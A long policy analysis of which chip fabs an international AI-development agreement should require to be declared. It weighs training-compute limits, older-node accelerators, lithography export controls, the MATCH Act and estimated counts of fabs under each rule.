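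Memory is also largely independent of the logic node, because it comes from other fabs. Bandwidth rose 73 percent from the V100 to the A100, from 900 GB/s to 1,555 GB/s, while arithmetic speed rose 150 percent, so the V100 has more bandwidth per operation. A new 12nm accelerator could use newer memory than NVIDIA had in 2017, if its maker could buy it.

### What 28nm could do

No widely used accelerator shows how well a 28nm chip could train modern models. NVIDIA's 28nm cards were graphics processors that researchers adapted to AI. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled* lists one that has no tensor cores or faster mode for 16-bit numbers and uses ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM. Much of the gap between 12nm and 28nm in the table exists because NVIDIA added tensor cores after it moved to newer nodes.

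Google built its first Tensor Processing Unit on a 28nm process, which shows that 28nm is fine enough for a large array of multipliers. The chip entered Google's data centres in 2015 and could perform 92 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second within 75 watts. It could run trained models but not train them, because training generally needs floating-point arithmetic, which takes larger circuits.

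As a rough estimate, a new training chip with the M40's 8 billion transistors would perform about 47 TFLOP/s, seven times as much as the M40, if it got as much speed from each transistor as the V100 does. That is optimistic because 28nm transistors switch more slowly and use more energy than the V100's, so a lower estimate is half that speed, about 24 TFLOP/s. At 250 watts per chip, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need 1,900 to 3,800 chips and 0.5 to 1 MW. The run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need 1 to 2 million chips and 240 to 480 MW.

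The estimate has a wide margin of error, and designing such a chip would take a skilled team several years. The draft would also forbid the work, because its research restrictions cover the design of more efficient AI chips. But a design team would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a factory, and someone may try during the decades the agreement is meant to last.

Training at the draft's limit doesn't become physically impossible at any node. Nodes older than 28nm only require more chips and power. In 2012 researchers in Toronto trained AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the current wave of AI, on two NVIDIA gaming cards made on a 40nm process. Each performed about 1.6 TFLOP/s at 244 watts. Reaching 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year would take about 57,000 of these cards and 14 MW. A modern design on the same process would again need far less, perhaps 5,000 to 10,000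 chips and 1.2 to 2.5 MW.

### Stacking chips to make up for older transistors

Huawei hopes to compensate for older lithography by stacking dies. Its method, LogicFolding, divides a block of logic between two or more dies and bonds them face to face with very dense connections. Ahmad and Wagner explain that signals can then take a short path through the bond instead of crossing a long stretch of one die. Long wires, and the amplifiers along them, account for much of the delay and energy use of a modern processor core, so shorter wires could make a chip faster and more efficient.

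So far this is mostly a roadmap. Huawei aims to raise the clock speed of its fastest phone core from 2.75 GHz to about 5 GHz by 2031. According to Ahmad and Wagner, it is testing cores at 3.1 and 3.39 GHz in the lab, with unknown power consumption, and everything faster is still in design, simulation or early research. The Kirin 9030, the most advanced SMIC-made chip with a published teardown, does not use LogicFolding.

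Daily Sabah reports that Huawei scheduled the first phone chips with LogicFolding for later in 2026 and plans to use it in Ascend accelerators by 2030. Huawei claimed that it would match the density of a 1.4nm process by 2031 but gave no independent performance data to support this. It also said that it had mass-produced 381 chips in six years under the broader principle behind the method, which is to cut signal travel time. Much ordinary chip design follows the same principle, so the number is not evidence that stacked logic works in volume.

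Even if Huawei meets its targets, stacking helps with training runs less than the density figures suggest. A training run depends on the total number of working transistors and the power they use, not on how many sit above each square millimetre of package. Three layers of logic, each as dense as the V100's, would exceed the A100's density per package. But a fab would have to make three dies for each package, and without savings from shorter wires, they would draw three times the power of one. One bad die would also ruin the stack unless the manufacturer removed it before bonding.

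The energy savings matter most. Suppose stacking cut the power of a 12nm accelerator by 30 percent, another illustrative figure. The V100-class run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would then draw about 77 MW instead of 110, still more than the 58 MW that A100s would need. Heat is also harder to remove from a stack. Huawei's chip head, He Tingbo, acknowledged that overheating and the lack of suitable design software remain major problems. An analyst quoted by Daily Sabah considered power and heat especially difficult in AI servers.

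Bonding memory directly onto logic made on a 14nm-class process could also help, by shortening the path between the two and raising bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can run a model. It would do less for training at the scale discussed here, because the V100 already has more bandwidth per operation than the A100. Until someone publishes measurements of such an accelerator in production, a drafter should treat it, like LogicFolding on Ascends, as a reason to review the rule, not to set it lower now.

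### The training limit decides the node

Proposed agreements differ by a factor of a thousand in how much computation they would allow for training. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, MIRI's draft has the lowest threshold for prohibiting training, at 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Another proposal sets the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>, and two more set it at 10<sup>27</sup>. Using older chips would make a violation of the highest threshold very conspicuous, but would barely make a violation of the lowest one easier to notice.

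A site's power draw is the best guide to whether anyone would notice it. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, because these need cooling towers or large chiller plants that look out of place on a small building. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Joshua Clymer's satellite-image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all those below. The boundary is approximate because only four were below 10 MW.

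They express the boundary as 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is right for H100s but too generous to a violator with older chips. A site with that much computing power would draw about 34 MW if it used V100s. The table therefore gives the total power of a site that could complete a run in a year, including the 40 percent for servers and cooling.

| Undeclared chips | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>27</sup> operations |
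|---|---|---|---|
| 7nm (A100) | 0.2 MW | 1.7 MW | 170 MW |
| 12nm (V100) | 0.3 MW | 3 MW | 310 MW |
| 28nm, new design (estimate) | 0.7 to 1.4 MW | 7 to 14 MW | 700 to 1,400 MW |
| 28nm (M40) | 5 MW | 47 MW | 4,700 MW |

If the limit is 10<sup>27</sup> operations, declarations need to cover 7nm but probably not less advanced nodes. A violator with 12nm chips would need a 310 MW site, far larger than the minimum size satellites can detect. A site with 7nm chips would be closer to the size a state might conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, or up to about 100 MW. A violator could also reduce the power needed at each site by splitting the run between two sites or letting it take two years.

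At a limit of 10<sup>25</sup>, the 12nm site shrinks to 3 MW, so 16/14/12nm fabs would have to be declared as well. M40s would still need a conspicuous site, and a new 28nm design would fall near the boundary. At 10<sup>24</sup>, every site in the table is below 10 MW. An agreement that tolerates a larger margin of computing power has to list fewer fabs.

The training limit is also likely to fall. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability, so an agreement would have to lower its threshold to keep covering the same capabilities. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body could lower the limit much faster than the parties could add fabs to the list, so a list that was only just long enough for the original limit could become too short the first time the limit was lowered.

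### Would a hidden data centre be the bigger problem?

Koopmanschap and Barten make the main argument against worrying about older fabs. They describe three controls on the supply of new chips: tracking each chip from the fab to a monitored data centre, blocking transfers outside the system, and controlling the fabs themselves. They expect the first two to keep working as the training threshold falls, because inspectors follow every chip regardless of the size of the cluster it joins. They expect fab controls to weaken as the threshold falls, because a violator needs fewer and simpler chips.

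Covert fabs are considered infeasible today, but they become feasible as the threshold falls. A fab would still be bigger and easier to find than a data centre capable of the same violation, so hidden data centres would escape detection first. Effort spent on primitive covert fabs would then do little good, because the agreement would already have failed at data centres.

For a secret fab, the ranking seems right even with DUV machines and old processes. The logic for 725 V100-class accelerators would fit on about 23 wafers if half the dies worked, but no one can build a fab small enough to make only 23 wafers. The plant would still need lithography, deposition, etching and cleaning equipment, filtered air, very pure water and specialised staff. By contrast, Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-metre shipping container with no distinctive external cooling.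 Those chips could reach the draft's limit in a year. A violator with V100s would need about as much power as three such containers.

The argument does not cover a fab that operates openly but falls outside the declaration criteria, such as SMIC's 7nm lines under an EUV-only threshold or a 14nm fab under a 7nm threshold. Such a fab is easy to find, but finding it does not give inspectors a right to count its output.

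An open but undeclared fab also makes the search for hidden data centres harder. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if an agreement controls all new chips, inspectors need to find hidden capacity only once, when the agreement begins, because existing chips will wear out or become obsolete and no new ones will replace them. If a fab keeps sending chips outside the system, inspectors have to keep searching. By their reasoning, hidden data centres are the hardest part of the problem, which is a reason to declare any fab that could keep supplying them.

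Existing chips weaken the case for extending declarations very far down the range of nodes at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten infer from Epoch AI's estimates that about a million of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips may have no identifiable owner. A state that wanted to exceed 10<sup>24</sup> operations would find it much easier to divert a hundred of those chips than to design a 28nm accelerator. Declaring 28nm fabs would add little protection while states could still do this. It would matter more after several years, since Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip remains useful for only a few years.

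### What each stopping point leaves open

A rule that stopped at 7nm would cover SMIC's N+2 and N+3 lines and whatever Hua Hong is preparing, but not lines that make V100-class accelerators. That omission is acceptable if the agreement prohibits only runs of around 10<sup>27</sup> operations, because a violator would need hundreds of thousands of these chips and a very visible site. MIRI's draft would need a broader rule, because 725 of them could defeat it. A 7nm cutoff would also miss the process Samsung calls 8nm, which it used to make NVIDIA's GA102, a graphics chip with 28.3 billion transistors and tensor cores.

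Extending the rule to 16/14/12nm would close that gap and cover every process on which NVIDIA has made a chip with tensor cores. A violator would then have to use old 28nm processors, such as NVIDIA's M40, or design a new accelerator for 28nm. Reaching even the draft's low limit with M40s would take 13,000 cards and a 5 MW site. At 10 percent utilisation, it would take about 46,000 cards and more than 16 MW, which satellites could probably detect. A new design could make the site much smaller, but the violator would need several years and a chip that nobody is known to have built.

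If declarations extended to 28nm, only 40nm and older processes would be exempt. This is the boundary Scher and colleagues use for chip sales to states outside the agreement. It offers the most protection against a new design and against future reductions in the limit, but it mainly guards against a route that would be slower and more expensive than diverting existing chips.

For an agreement with a training limit of 10<sup>24</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the evidence supports declaring logic fabs at 16/14/12nm and more advanced nodes from the beginning. The case for adding 28nm fabs grows stronger as existing accelerators disappear and the limit falls. If the parties expect to need that addition, they should write it into the original text, to take effect at a set date or training limit, because under the draft's rules either founding member could veto it later.

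## What should the rule measure?

A duty to declare fabs at 16/14/12nm and more advanced nodes needs a test that inspectors can apply to a particular fab. A node name is a weak test by itself, because chipmakers choose the names. The rule could instead depend on which machines a fab has, how well they perform, or what its circuits look like under a microscope. Export law has used versions of all of these tests since 2022. Chinese chipmakers have had strong reasons to look for gaps in those rules, so the rules are the best available evidence of how well each test would withstand evasion.

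The table gives one possible wording for each of five criteria. Every wording completes the sentence "A logic fab is declarable if ...".

| Criterion | Wording |
|---|---|
| Possession of EUV machines | it has a lithography machine that uses light with a wavelength below 15 nm |
| Possession of immersion machines | it has a lithography machine that exposes wafers through a liquid, or an EUV machine |
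| Machine performance | it has a lithography machine with a calculated half-pitch of 45 nm or less and an overlay of 2.40 nm or less |
| Reported node name | its operator describes any process it runs as 16nm or a smaller number |
| Measured features | it works on logic wafers that have non-planar transistors, or wiring at a pitch of 70 nm or less |

A non-planar transistor has a channel that stands up from the wafer's surface, like the fins in SMIC's chips, so the gate can control it from several sides.

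### Counting machines

An EUV test is easy to check against ASML's records, but it would leave out every line SMIC has used to make AI chips. It would also leave out a TSMC fab that runs only a 12nm process, even though 725 V100s from such a fab could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft.

An immersion test would cover both. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan withhold EUV and immersion machines from China. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the commission wanted to constrain Chinese production at 16nm and below, the range it considered most useful for AI. A declaration rule would need the same boundary under a low training limit.

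Dry DUV machines would stay outside the rule. They use the same 193 nm light as immersion machines but have air under the lens, which limits their numerical aperture to about 0.93. The smallest pitch they can print in one exposure is therefore about 104 nm in theory, or about 116 nm with the margin that immersion machines need in production. SADP would halve the 116 nm pitch to 58 nm, which is finer than the 64 nm wire pitch of a 16nm process. Holes and cuts would be the main obstacle, because they would need roughly twice as many exposures as on an immersion machine. No company has announced a 16nm process made this way, but a state cut off from immersion machines might try it. CSIS noted in 2023 that dry machines were the most advanced type that SMEE, China's leading lithography company, was marketing.

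The bigger weakness of an immersion test is that it is too broad. The same machine can print a 28nm chip with single exposures or the critical layers of a 7nm chip with several, so owning one is weak evidence of what a fab makes.

### Judging machines by performance

An immersion test treats a machine from 2007 like the latest model. Dutch and US export rules distinguish between them in two steps. Officials first calculate the finest half-pitch a machine can print in theory and compare it with a limit of 45 nm. Immersion machines can reach 36 nm, which is within the limit, but dry machines can reach only 52 nm. Officials then consider same-machine overlay, which is how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern with one it printed earlier.

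The Dutch rule that took effect in September 2023 required an export licence for immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. It covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later models but not the older NXT:1980 series, which has an overlay of about 1.6 nm. Most of the roughly 90 immersion machines that Chinese buyers acquired in 2024 came from that older series, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

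The limit was close to the performance of the newest machines, but a 7nm process needs much less precision. Two exposures that each land within 1.6 nm of their target are typically misaligned with each other by about 2.3 nm, which leaves some room for other errors within the 3.6 nm that the IRDS roadmap allows at that node. The older machines can also print lines as fine as the newer ones. A fab using them would have lower yields and slower production, both of which SMIC was willing to accept.

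The United States raised the limit in October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) extended controls to machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. The bureau claimed authority over foreign-made machines in that range if they contained any American parts and were going to a fab that makes advanced chips. The Netherlands followed in September 2024 by requiring its own licences for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The American Enterprise Institute describes the delay as a two-year window for stockpiling. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024.

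The Dutch extension requires a licence for sales but does not ban them. In November 2025, McGuire testified that US and allied rules still let China import some DUV machines it needs for advanced chips.

Even a 2.40 nm overlay limit would be too low for a declaration rule that extends to 16/14nm. If the tolerable error grows in proportion to the pitch, an error of 3.6 nm at a 40 nm wire pitch is equivalent to about 5.8 nm at a 64 nm pitch. A machine from around 2010 with a 3 nm overlay would misalign two exposures by about 4.2 nm, which is within that tolerance. On paper, it could print a 16nm process, but the rule would not cover it because its overlay is above 2.40 nm.

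A machine's performance can also change after the sale. The American Enterprise Institute reports that Chinese firms upgraded machines ASML had legally shipped to them. In December 2024 the United States restricted software that could reconfigure DUV machines for multipatterning. A treaty would therefore have to specify whether the limit applies to a machine's performance at delivery or its current performance. To check current performance, inspectors would have to print test wafers and measure them, but an operator could load a poor calibration before the visit to make the machine seem less capable.

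The American Enterprise Institute nevertheless argues that export controls should be based on performance. It objects to rules that depend on the node or end use a buyer declares, because a machine bought for mature chips can later make advanced ones. It lists aperture, overlay, wavelength and immersion as properties regulators can measure, and proposes thresholds that separate machines suited to advanced production from the rest. Officials would no longer have to prove that anyone intended to misuse a machine. The institute expects some buyers to import restricted parts separately and assemble them in China, so it would later extend the controls to vital components.

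The case against trusting a buyer's description is strong, but the paper sets no numbers. The Dutch limit was already a rule about what machines can do, and the problem in 2023 was the number it used. The paper's example of a misused machine is also odd. It cites a scanner designed for 28nm that SMIC has been testing for 7nm chips, which matches the Chinese-made immersion machine that SMIC began testing in September 2025. No export licence would have stopped that machine.

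### Names and measurements

The US definition of an advanced logic chip uses both the name of the production process and a physical feature that can be checked. Since October 2022, US rules have covered logic chips that have non-planar transistors or come from a production process of 16/14nm or less. Because either criterion is enough, a company couldn't avoid the rules by renaming its 14nm process "17nm". The fins of its non-planar transistors would still be visible under an electron microscope.

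A rule based only on a process's name would cover companies that describe their processes honestly, but others could easily avoid it, as the memory maker CXMT shows. Its memory chips had a half-pitch of 18 nm, which put them under the 2022 US controls. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT renamed the process from 17 nm or 18.5 nm to 19 nm. The 2023 US rules also changed how half-pitch is calculated, which moved CXMT's process a nanometre or two outside the limit although the process had not changed.

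A measured quantity is therefore only as reliable as the formula used to calculate it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) later replaced the half-pitch test for this kind of memory with one based on the area of a memory cell, with a limit of 0.0019 square micrometres, and the number of bits per square millimetre. A declaration rule for logic would need to specify just as precisely which wires inspectors measure, in which direction and on which layer.

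A pitch of 70 nm would be a good limit for wiring because it is just below the finest pitch that a DUV machine can print in one exposure. A fab that makes wires with a finer pitch must be using multipatterning or EUV. The limit excludes 28nm processes and includes 20nm ones. The transistor test covers some processes that the wiring test would miss, such as Intel's 22nm process, which had fins but a minimum wire pitch of about 80 nm.

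Transistor density is a less suitable measure. A limit of 20 million transistors per square millimetre would separate NVIDIA's 16nm P100, at about 25 million, from its 28nm M40, at about 13 million. But density depends on the design as well as the process, so a chipmaker could get under the limit by spreading the circuits out or adding large blocks that hold few transistors, and still make a useful accelerator. Stacked logic causes the opposite problem, since two layers of an older process can have the density of a newer one.

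Inspectors would have to cut up some dies to measure these features, but they would need only a yes or no on the transistor type and one pitch, not the whole recipe. Operators would find it difficult to hide the relevant wafers at short notice before a visit, because an advanced wafer spends months in the fab. Fins also form near the start of the process, so most unfinished wafers would already show them, even those without wiring.

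Measured features are the most direct evidence that a fab makes advanced logic. Their main weakness is that they are not available for a fab that will start next year.

### Present activity or potential

US export rules depend mostly on what a fab makes now. According to CSIS, the 2022 rules divided equipment into machines that only advanced fabs need and "node-agnostic" machines that older fabs use too. SMIC's 14nm fabs could buy neither kind from American suppliers without a licence, which officials would refuse by default. Its 28nm fabs could still buy the node-agnostic machines. This avoided restricting ordinary chipmaking but gave SMIC a reason to keep a building officially at 28nm for as long as possible.

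The rule could instead measure what a fab could make with its present equipment, but that is hard to judge objectively. A fab with immersion machines may lack the etching and deposition tools for SAQP, or engineers who know how to combine them. Its owner would deny that it could make 7nm chips, a rival government would disagree, and neither could prove its case without a trial run. MIRI's phrase "potentially producing AI chips" is open to this dispute.

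The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids part of the problem by covering both past and expected activity. For certain chemicals, a state must declare a plant that exceeded a set quantity in any of the previous three years or is expected to exceed it in the next one. Drafters could copy this for fabs by making a site declarable if it has processed wafers with the measured features in the past three years or its operator plans to do so within twelve months. The three-year period would prevent an operator from pausing production to drop off the list.

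An operator can easily deny a plan, so the agreement would also need a check that does not depend on the operator's intentions. This could be a short equipment report, in which every site with an immersion or EUV machine gives the machine's serial number and location. Only sites that met the wafer test would make a full declaration. If a 28nm fab then added several immersion machines, the other parties could ask why before the fab produced its first advanced chip.

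### How the MATCH Act combines the tests

US lawmakers have drafted the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would tighten US controls on chipmaking equipment and press allied governments to do the same. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the US controls had not changed substantively since December 2024.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (April 2026) has the fullest available wording. It defines a "key semiconductor manufacturing facility" partly by what the facility makes. Any site in China or another "country of concern" qualifies if it is "engaged in the production of advanced-node integrated circuits". This wording covers what a site makes now, and it uses the US definition of those circuits as it stood on January 1, 2026. Because the date is fixed, a later change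 to a formula could not quietly remove a fab from coverage, as happened with CXMT, but the definition also cannot adjust as the technology changes.

The bill adds a test of ownership. By reference to an earlier defence law, it covers every facility of SMIC and certain other restricted companies, whatever the facility makes. It also covers the facilities of Chinese equipment makers. Under this rule, a company gains nothing by relabelling a building, but it could still set up a new affiliate. Patel and colleagues describe Huawei's partners doing this faster than US officials could update their lists.

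For equipment, the bill starts with machines that no country of concern makes in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. At a minimum, it covers several existing export categories, including the one with the overlay limits. Hindustan Times expects the bill to cover most of the DUV machines China can still buy.

Allies would have 240 days to adopt matching controls, after which Washington would apply its own to their exports. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reported a 150-day deadline in an earlier version. The House text would expire after five years.

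The bill was introduced on April 2 and approved by the House Foreign Affairs Committee on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). In November the Dutch government called the bill's reach over foreign exports unacceptable and said it preferred to decide licences case by case, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). In early December Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed. Negotiators had also replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines with a requirement that companies get US permission.

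### Denying machines and reporting them

The best threshold for a declaration rule can differ from the one in export law, because export law determines whether a fab can get a machine, while a declaration rule determines only whether the fab has to report it.

An export limit that is too broad reduces ASML's sales and stops makers of ordinary chips from expanding. China accounted for 19 percent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Hindustan Times reports, so the company and the Dutch government have good reason to want a narrow limit. Under an overly broad reporting duty, members would have to do more paperwork, accept some inspections and give up some secrecy, but this would harm them much less than losing access to equipment. A declaration rule can therefore include older machines that few governments would agree to ban.

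Export controls also work best at the point of sale. Patel and colleagues conclude that officials should assume they cannot control how China uses a machine once it is in the country. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an overview by an AI policy institute, adds that US inspectors need the Chinese authorities' permission to check how machines are used. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese fabs already have at least 340 DUV machines. A duty to declare would cover all of these machines, and under an agreement China would have consented to inspections in advance.

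An agreement would have to apply to both sides. The MATCH Act covers countries of concern and exempts existing foreign-owned plants within them, but China would be unlikely to declare SMIC's fabs unless Intel's were declarable on the same terms. The bill's equipment test would also be a poor fit for an agreement. If China learned to make good immersion machines in volume, they would stop being chokepoints and Washington would have less reason to restrict them, but inspectors would have more need to know about them.

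Declarations and export controls can undermine each other. If China declared every immersion machine by building, US officials would know which deliveries and service visits to block. Beijing could reasonably expect such a declaration to lead to more orders like the one that halted shipments to two Hua Hong plants in April 2026. The agreement would probably have to forbid parties from using declarations to enforce export controls, and Washington might find that hard to accept.

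Servicing creates a similar conflict. ASML's engineers know where many machines are and how their owners use them, so its service records could help an authority check equipment reports. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist, told Hindustan Times that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, they would probably pass to a Chinese company that could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart. The authority would then lose its best outside record of the existing machines.

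### Five hard cases

The table applies the five wordings to fabs that have no EUV machines. It leaves out memory fabs because all five are limited to "logic" fabs.

| Site | EUV | Immersion | Performance | Node name | Measured features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28nm fab with immersion machines | No | Yes | Depends on the model | No | No |
| Pilot line for a 7nm-class process | No | Yes | Probably | If the operator names it | Yes |
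| "Mature" building that prints layers for an advanced fab next door | No | Yes | Probably | No | Yes, if inspectors find the wafers |
| 7nm-class fab with only Chinese-made scanners | No | Yes | Unknown | If the operator is honest | Yes |

China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28nm chips, according to Hindustan Times, and most of them go into products such as cars and consumer electronics. The authority would learn little about AI from a full declaration by every 28nm fab with immersion machines. But Hua Hong was reportedly preparing a 7nm process at Fab 6 while its website still listed the plant as 28nm and 22nm. An equipment report every few months would give the other parties a chance to notice such a conversion before it was complete.

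**A memory fab that uses SAQP** makes chips whose wires are far closer together than 70 nm, so a pitch test without the word "logic" would cover it by mistake. The exemption is sensible because skill at SAQP alone does not enable a fab to make processors, and an agreement can track high-bandwidth memory under a separate rule. Samsung makes both memory and logic chips on the same sites in South Korea, so the exemption should apply to a production line, not a company or campus. The line's immersion machines should still appear in the equipment report in case the owner moves them.

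Companies use pilot lines to develop a process before mass production, and may claim that these lines are laboratories, not factories. US rules leave room for that claim because they refer to a "production" node. A declaration rule could exempt lines below a certain output, but the cutoff would have to be very low, because the chips from 6 to 12 wafers could be enough to reach the training limit in MIRI's draft. It would be safer to cover any site that works on such wafers, including research institutes, and let the authority inspect small lines less often.

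According to Patel and colleagues, an overhead track joins two of SMIC's fabs into one continuous cleanroom, but the US Entity List, which names buyers that need a licence, includes only one of them. The analysts infer that wafers cross between the two fabs but give no direct evidence. Their broader point holds even if they are wrong about this pair, because they also describe an unrestricted company building a cleanroom across the street from a restricted one, and suppliers can deliver machines to a warehouse from which the buyer can move them anywhere.

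A declaration rule would work better if it covered any building that performs even one step on a wafer with the measured features, whoever owns the building and whatever process it officially runs. If the rule instead treated connected buildings as one site, an operator could avoid being counted as one site by removing the track between the buildings and moving wafers in sealed carriers.

**A fab with Chinese-made scanners** is no longer a hypothetical case, although little about the machines is confirmed. In July 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines and planned to produce about five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. A single unnamed source then told Reuters that the company was Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, according to *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet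 chipmaking tools, source says* in The Straits Times. Corporate records confirm that Aishengna has two state-owned shareholders and shares an address with Yuliangsheng, the lithography start-up whose machine SMIC has been testing. Aishengna has disclosed nothing about its operations, and the reported customers, SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, did not respond to questions.

Reuters' source said the machines needed more testing and remained far behind ASML's. JP Morgan Chase analysts similarly noted that making a handful of machines is different from making ones that hold their overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers. Some critical parts still come from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers slowed production in 2026, according to DonanımHaber's *Çin'den ASML'ye meydan okuma*, a Turkish summary of The Information's report.

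Even poor machines could matter to an agreement. An ASML immersion machine that runs at half its maximum speed and makes 100 passes per wafer can process about 12,000 wafers a year. If 20 Chinese machines each processed a tenth of that, together they would process 24,000 wafers a year, at least four times as many as a training run the size of Grok 4's would need. The Chinese machines may not have good enough overlay for the critical layers of a 7nm chip, but a fab could use them for the coarser layers and keep its ASML machines for the critical ones.

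A performance test would be especially weak for Chinese-made machines, because nobody outside China knows their overlay. A machine might also be too inaccurate to meet the test's threshold at first, then meet it after an upgrade. A test based on immersion would cover these machines from the first day, as long as it did not name ASML or Nikon. The authority would still have no foreign seller's records to compare with China's report.

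China's work on EUV could eventually create the same problem for an EUV test. According to The Straits Times, Reuters reported in December 2025, citing unnamed sources, that China had built a prototype EUV machine but was still years from using it in production. A prototype in a laboratory would not make any logic fab declarable under the wording above. If China later built more EUV machines, ASML's records would no longer show where all the world's EUV machines were. An agreement could prepare for this by requiring every maker of immersion or EUV machines to report each one it completes. Aishengna would then have to report from its first deliveries, years before a Chinese EUV machine reached a fab.

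## How many fabs would a wider rule cover, and could inspectors check them?

A rule covering every logic fab with immersion machines would include perhaps six times as many sites as an EUV-only rule. No known public source counts the fabs under either rule, so any figure is an estimate pieced together from lists made for other purposes.

### What public records show

ASML's annual reports give the number of machines it sells, including 44 EUV and 129 immersion machines in 2024, and break down sales by region, but they don't identify the fab that received each machine. Customs statistics don't either, because they record imports by country and broad type of equipment. The industry association SEMI sells a database of individual fabs, but only subscribers can check it.

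Chipmakers differ in how much they disclose. TSMC names its fabs and publishes its revenue by process node. SMIC used to publish revenue by node too, but its quarterly results now break down wafer revenue by wafer size instead, which puts 7nm and 55nm chips in the same category.

The most useful free list is in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, but it is more than five years old. It gives the most advanced process, at 45nm or below, that each chipmaker ran in each country. That range suits an immersion rule well because most chipmakers adopted immersion machines at 45nm. Intel was the exception and made its 45nm chips with dry machines and double patterning.

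Khan's list has 15 entries, each pairing a logic chipmaker with a country. Ten are at 16/14nm or below, and only two, TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, were using EUV in production at the time. But one entry can cover many fabs. SMIC's single entry, at 14nm, also covers all its 28nm and 40nm plants in China. The list leaves out Hua Hong and the Taiwanese fabs of United Microelectronics (UMC), a large contract chipmaker. It therefore undercounts fabs most for the widest rule.

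### An estimate for each rule

The estimates in the table start from Khan's list and add fabs that companies have since opened or begun to equip. They count each numbered fab as one site, even if it has several buildings, and exclude research institutes.

| Rule | Logic fabs worldwide | Of which in China | Main companies added |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines present | 12 to 16 | None | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Rapidus |
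| 16/14nm or below | 25 to 35 | 4 to 8 | SMIC, Hua Hong, GlobalFoundries, UMC |
| Any immersion machine | 70 to 110 | 25 to 40 | Renesas, STMicroelectronics, Nexchip |

The EUV figure is the most reliable. TSMC has about five EUV fabs in Taiwan and one in Arizona. Samsung has two or three in South Korea and has been equipping one in Texas. Intel has EUV machines in Oregon, Arizona and Ireland, and Rapidus, a government-backed Japanese company, has a pilot line in Hokkaido. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly puts the number of facilities that make cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20.

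Extending the rule to 16/14nm roughly doubles the list. It adds SMIC's advanced lines, GlobalFoundries in New York State, and older fabs owned by companies already on the list, such as Intel's in Israel and TSMC's in Nanjing. The main uncertainty is how many plants connected with Huawei are running in China, and on what process.

A rule covering fabs that use immersion lithography would add fabs in Germany, Singapore, Japan and France, along with most of SMIC's large plants. Many of them make chips for cars, displays and household electronics. The range for the number of fabs is wide because companies that make chips at 65nm to 40nm rarely disclose whether they use immersion or dry machines.

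The definition of a fab could change all three figures. TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan has at least eight phases, each about as large as an ordinary fab. If an agreement counted buildings instead of numbered fabs, the EUV figure might double, even though inspectors would have the same facilities to visit.

Measured by equipment spending, a wider rule would have covered much more of China's chip industry in 2021. Khan projected that fabs in China would spend $13.2 billion on equipment that year, with 8.2 percent going to processes at 16nm or below, 56.4 percent to those at 28nm or below and 72.7 percent to those at 45nm or below. Moving the boundary from 16nm to 45nm would have raised the covered spending from about $1.1 billion to $9.6 billion. These figures predate the US controls of 2022. They also include memory and spending by foreign companies, which then owned more than 40 percent of China's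 chipmaking capacity.

### How each side would see the asymmetry

Under an EUV-only threshold, most of the declared fabs would be in Taiwan, the United States and South Korea. China would declare none.

A rule that covered only fabs with EUV machines would be hard to defend in Washington. Officials would have to ask Intel to admit international inspectors while SMIC admitted none, and a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Supporters could reply that fabs with EUV machines make nearly all the world's AI computing power, so inspectors would cover most of what matters. But SMIC could still supply enough accelerators for a prohibited training run, and senators would probably hear that objection before the supporters' argument.

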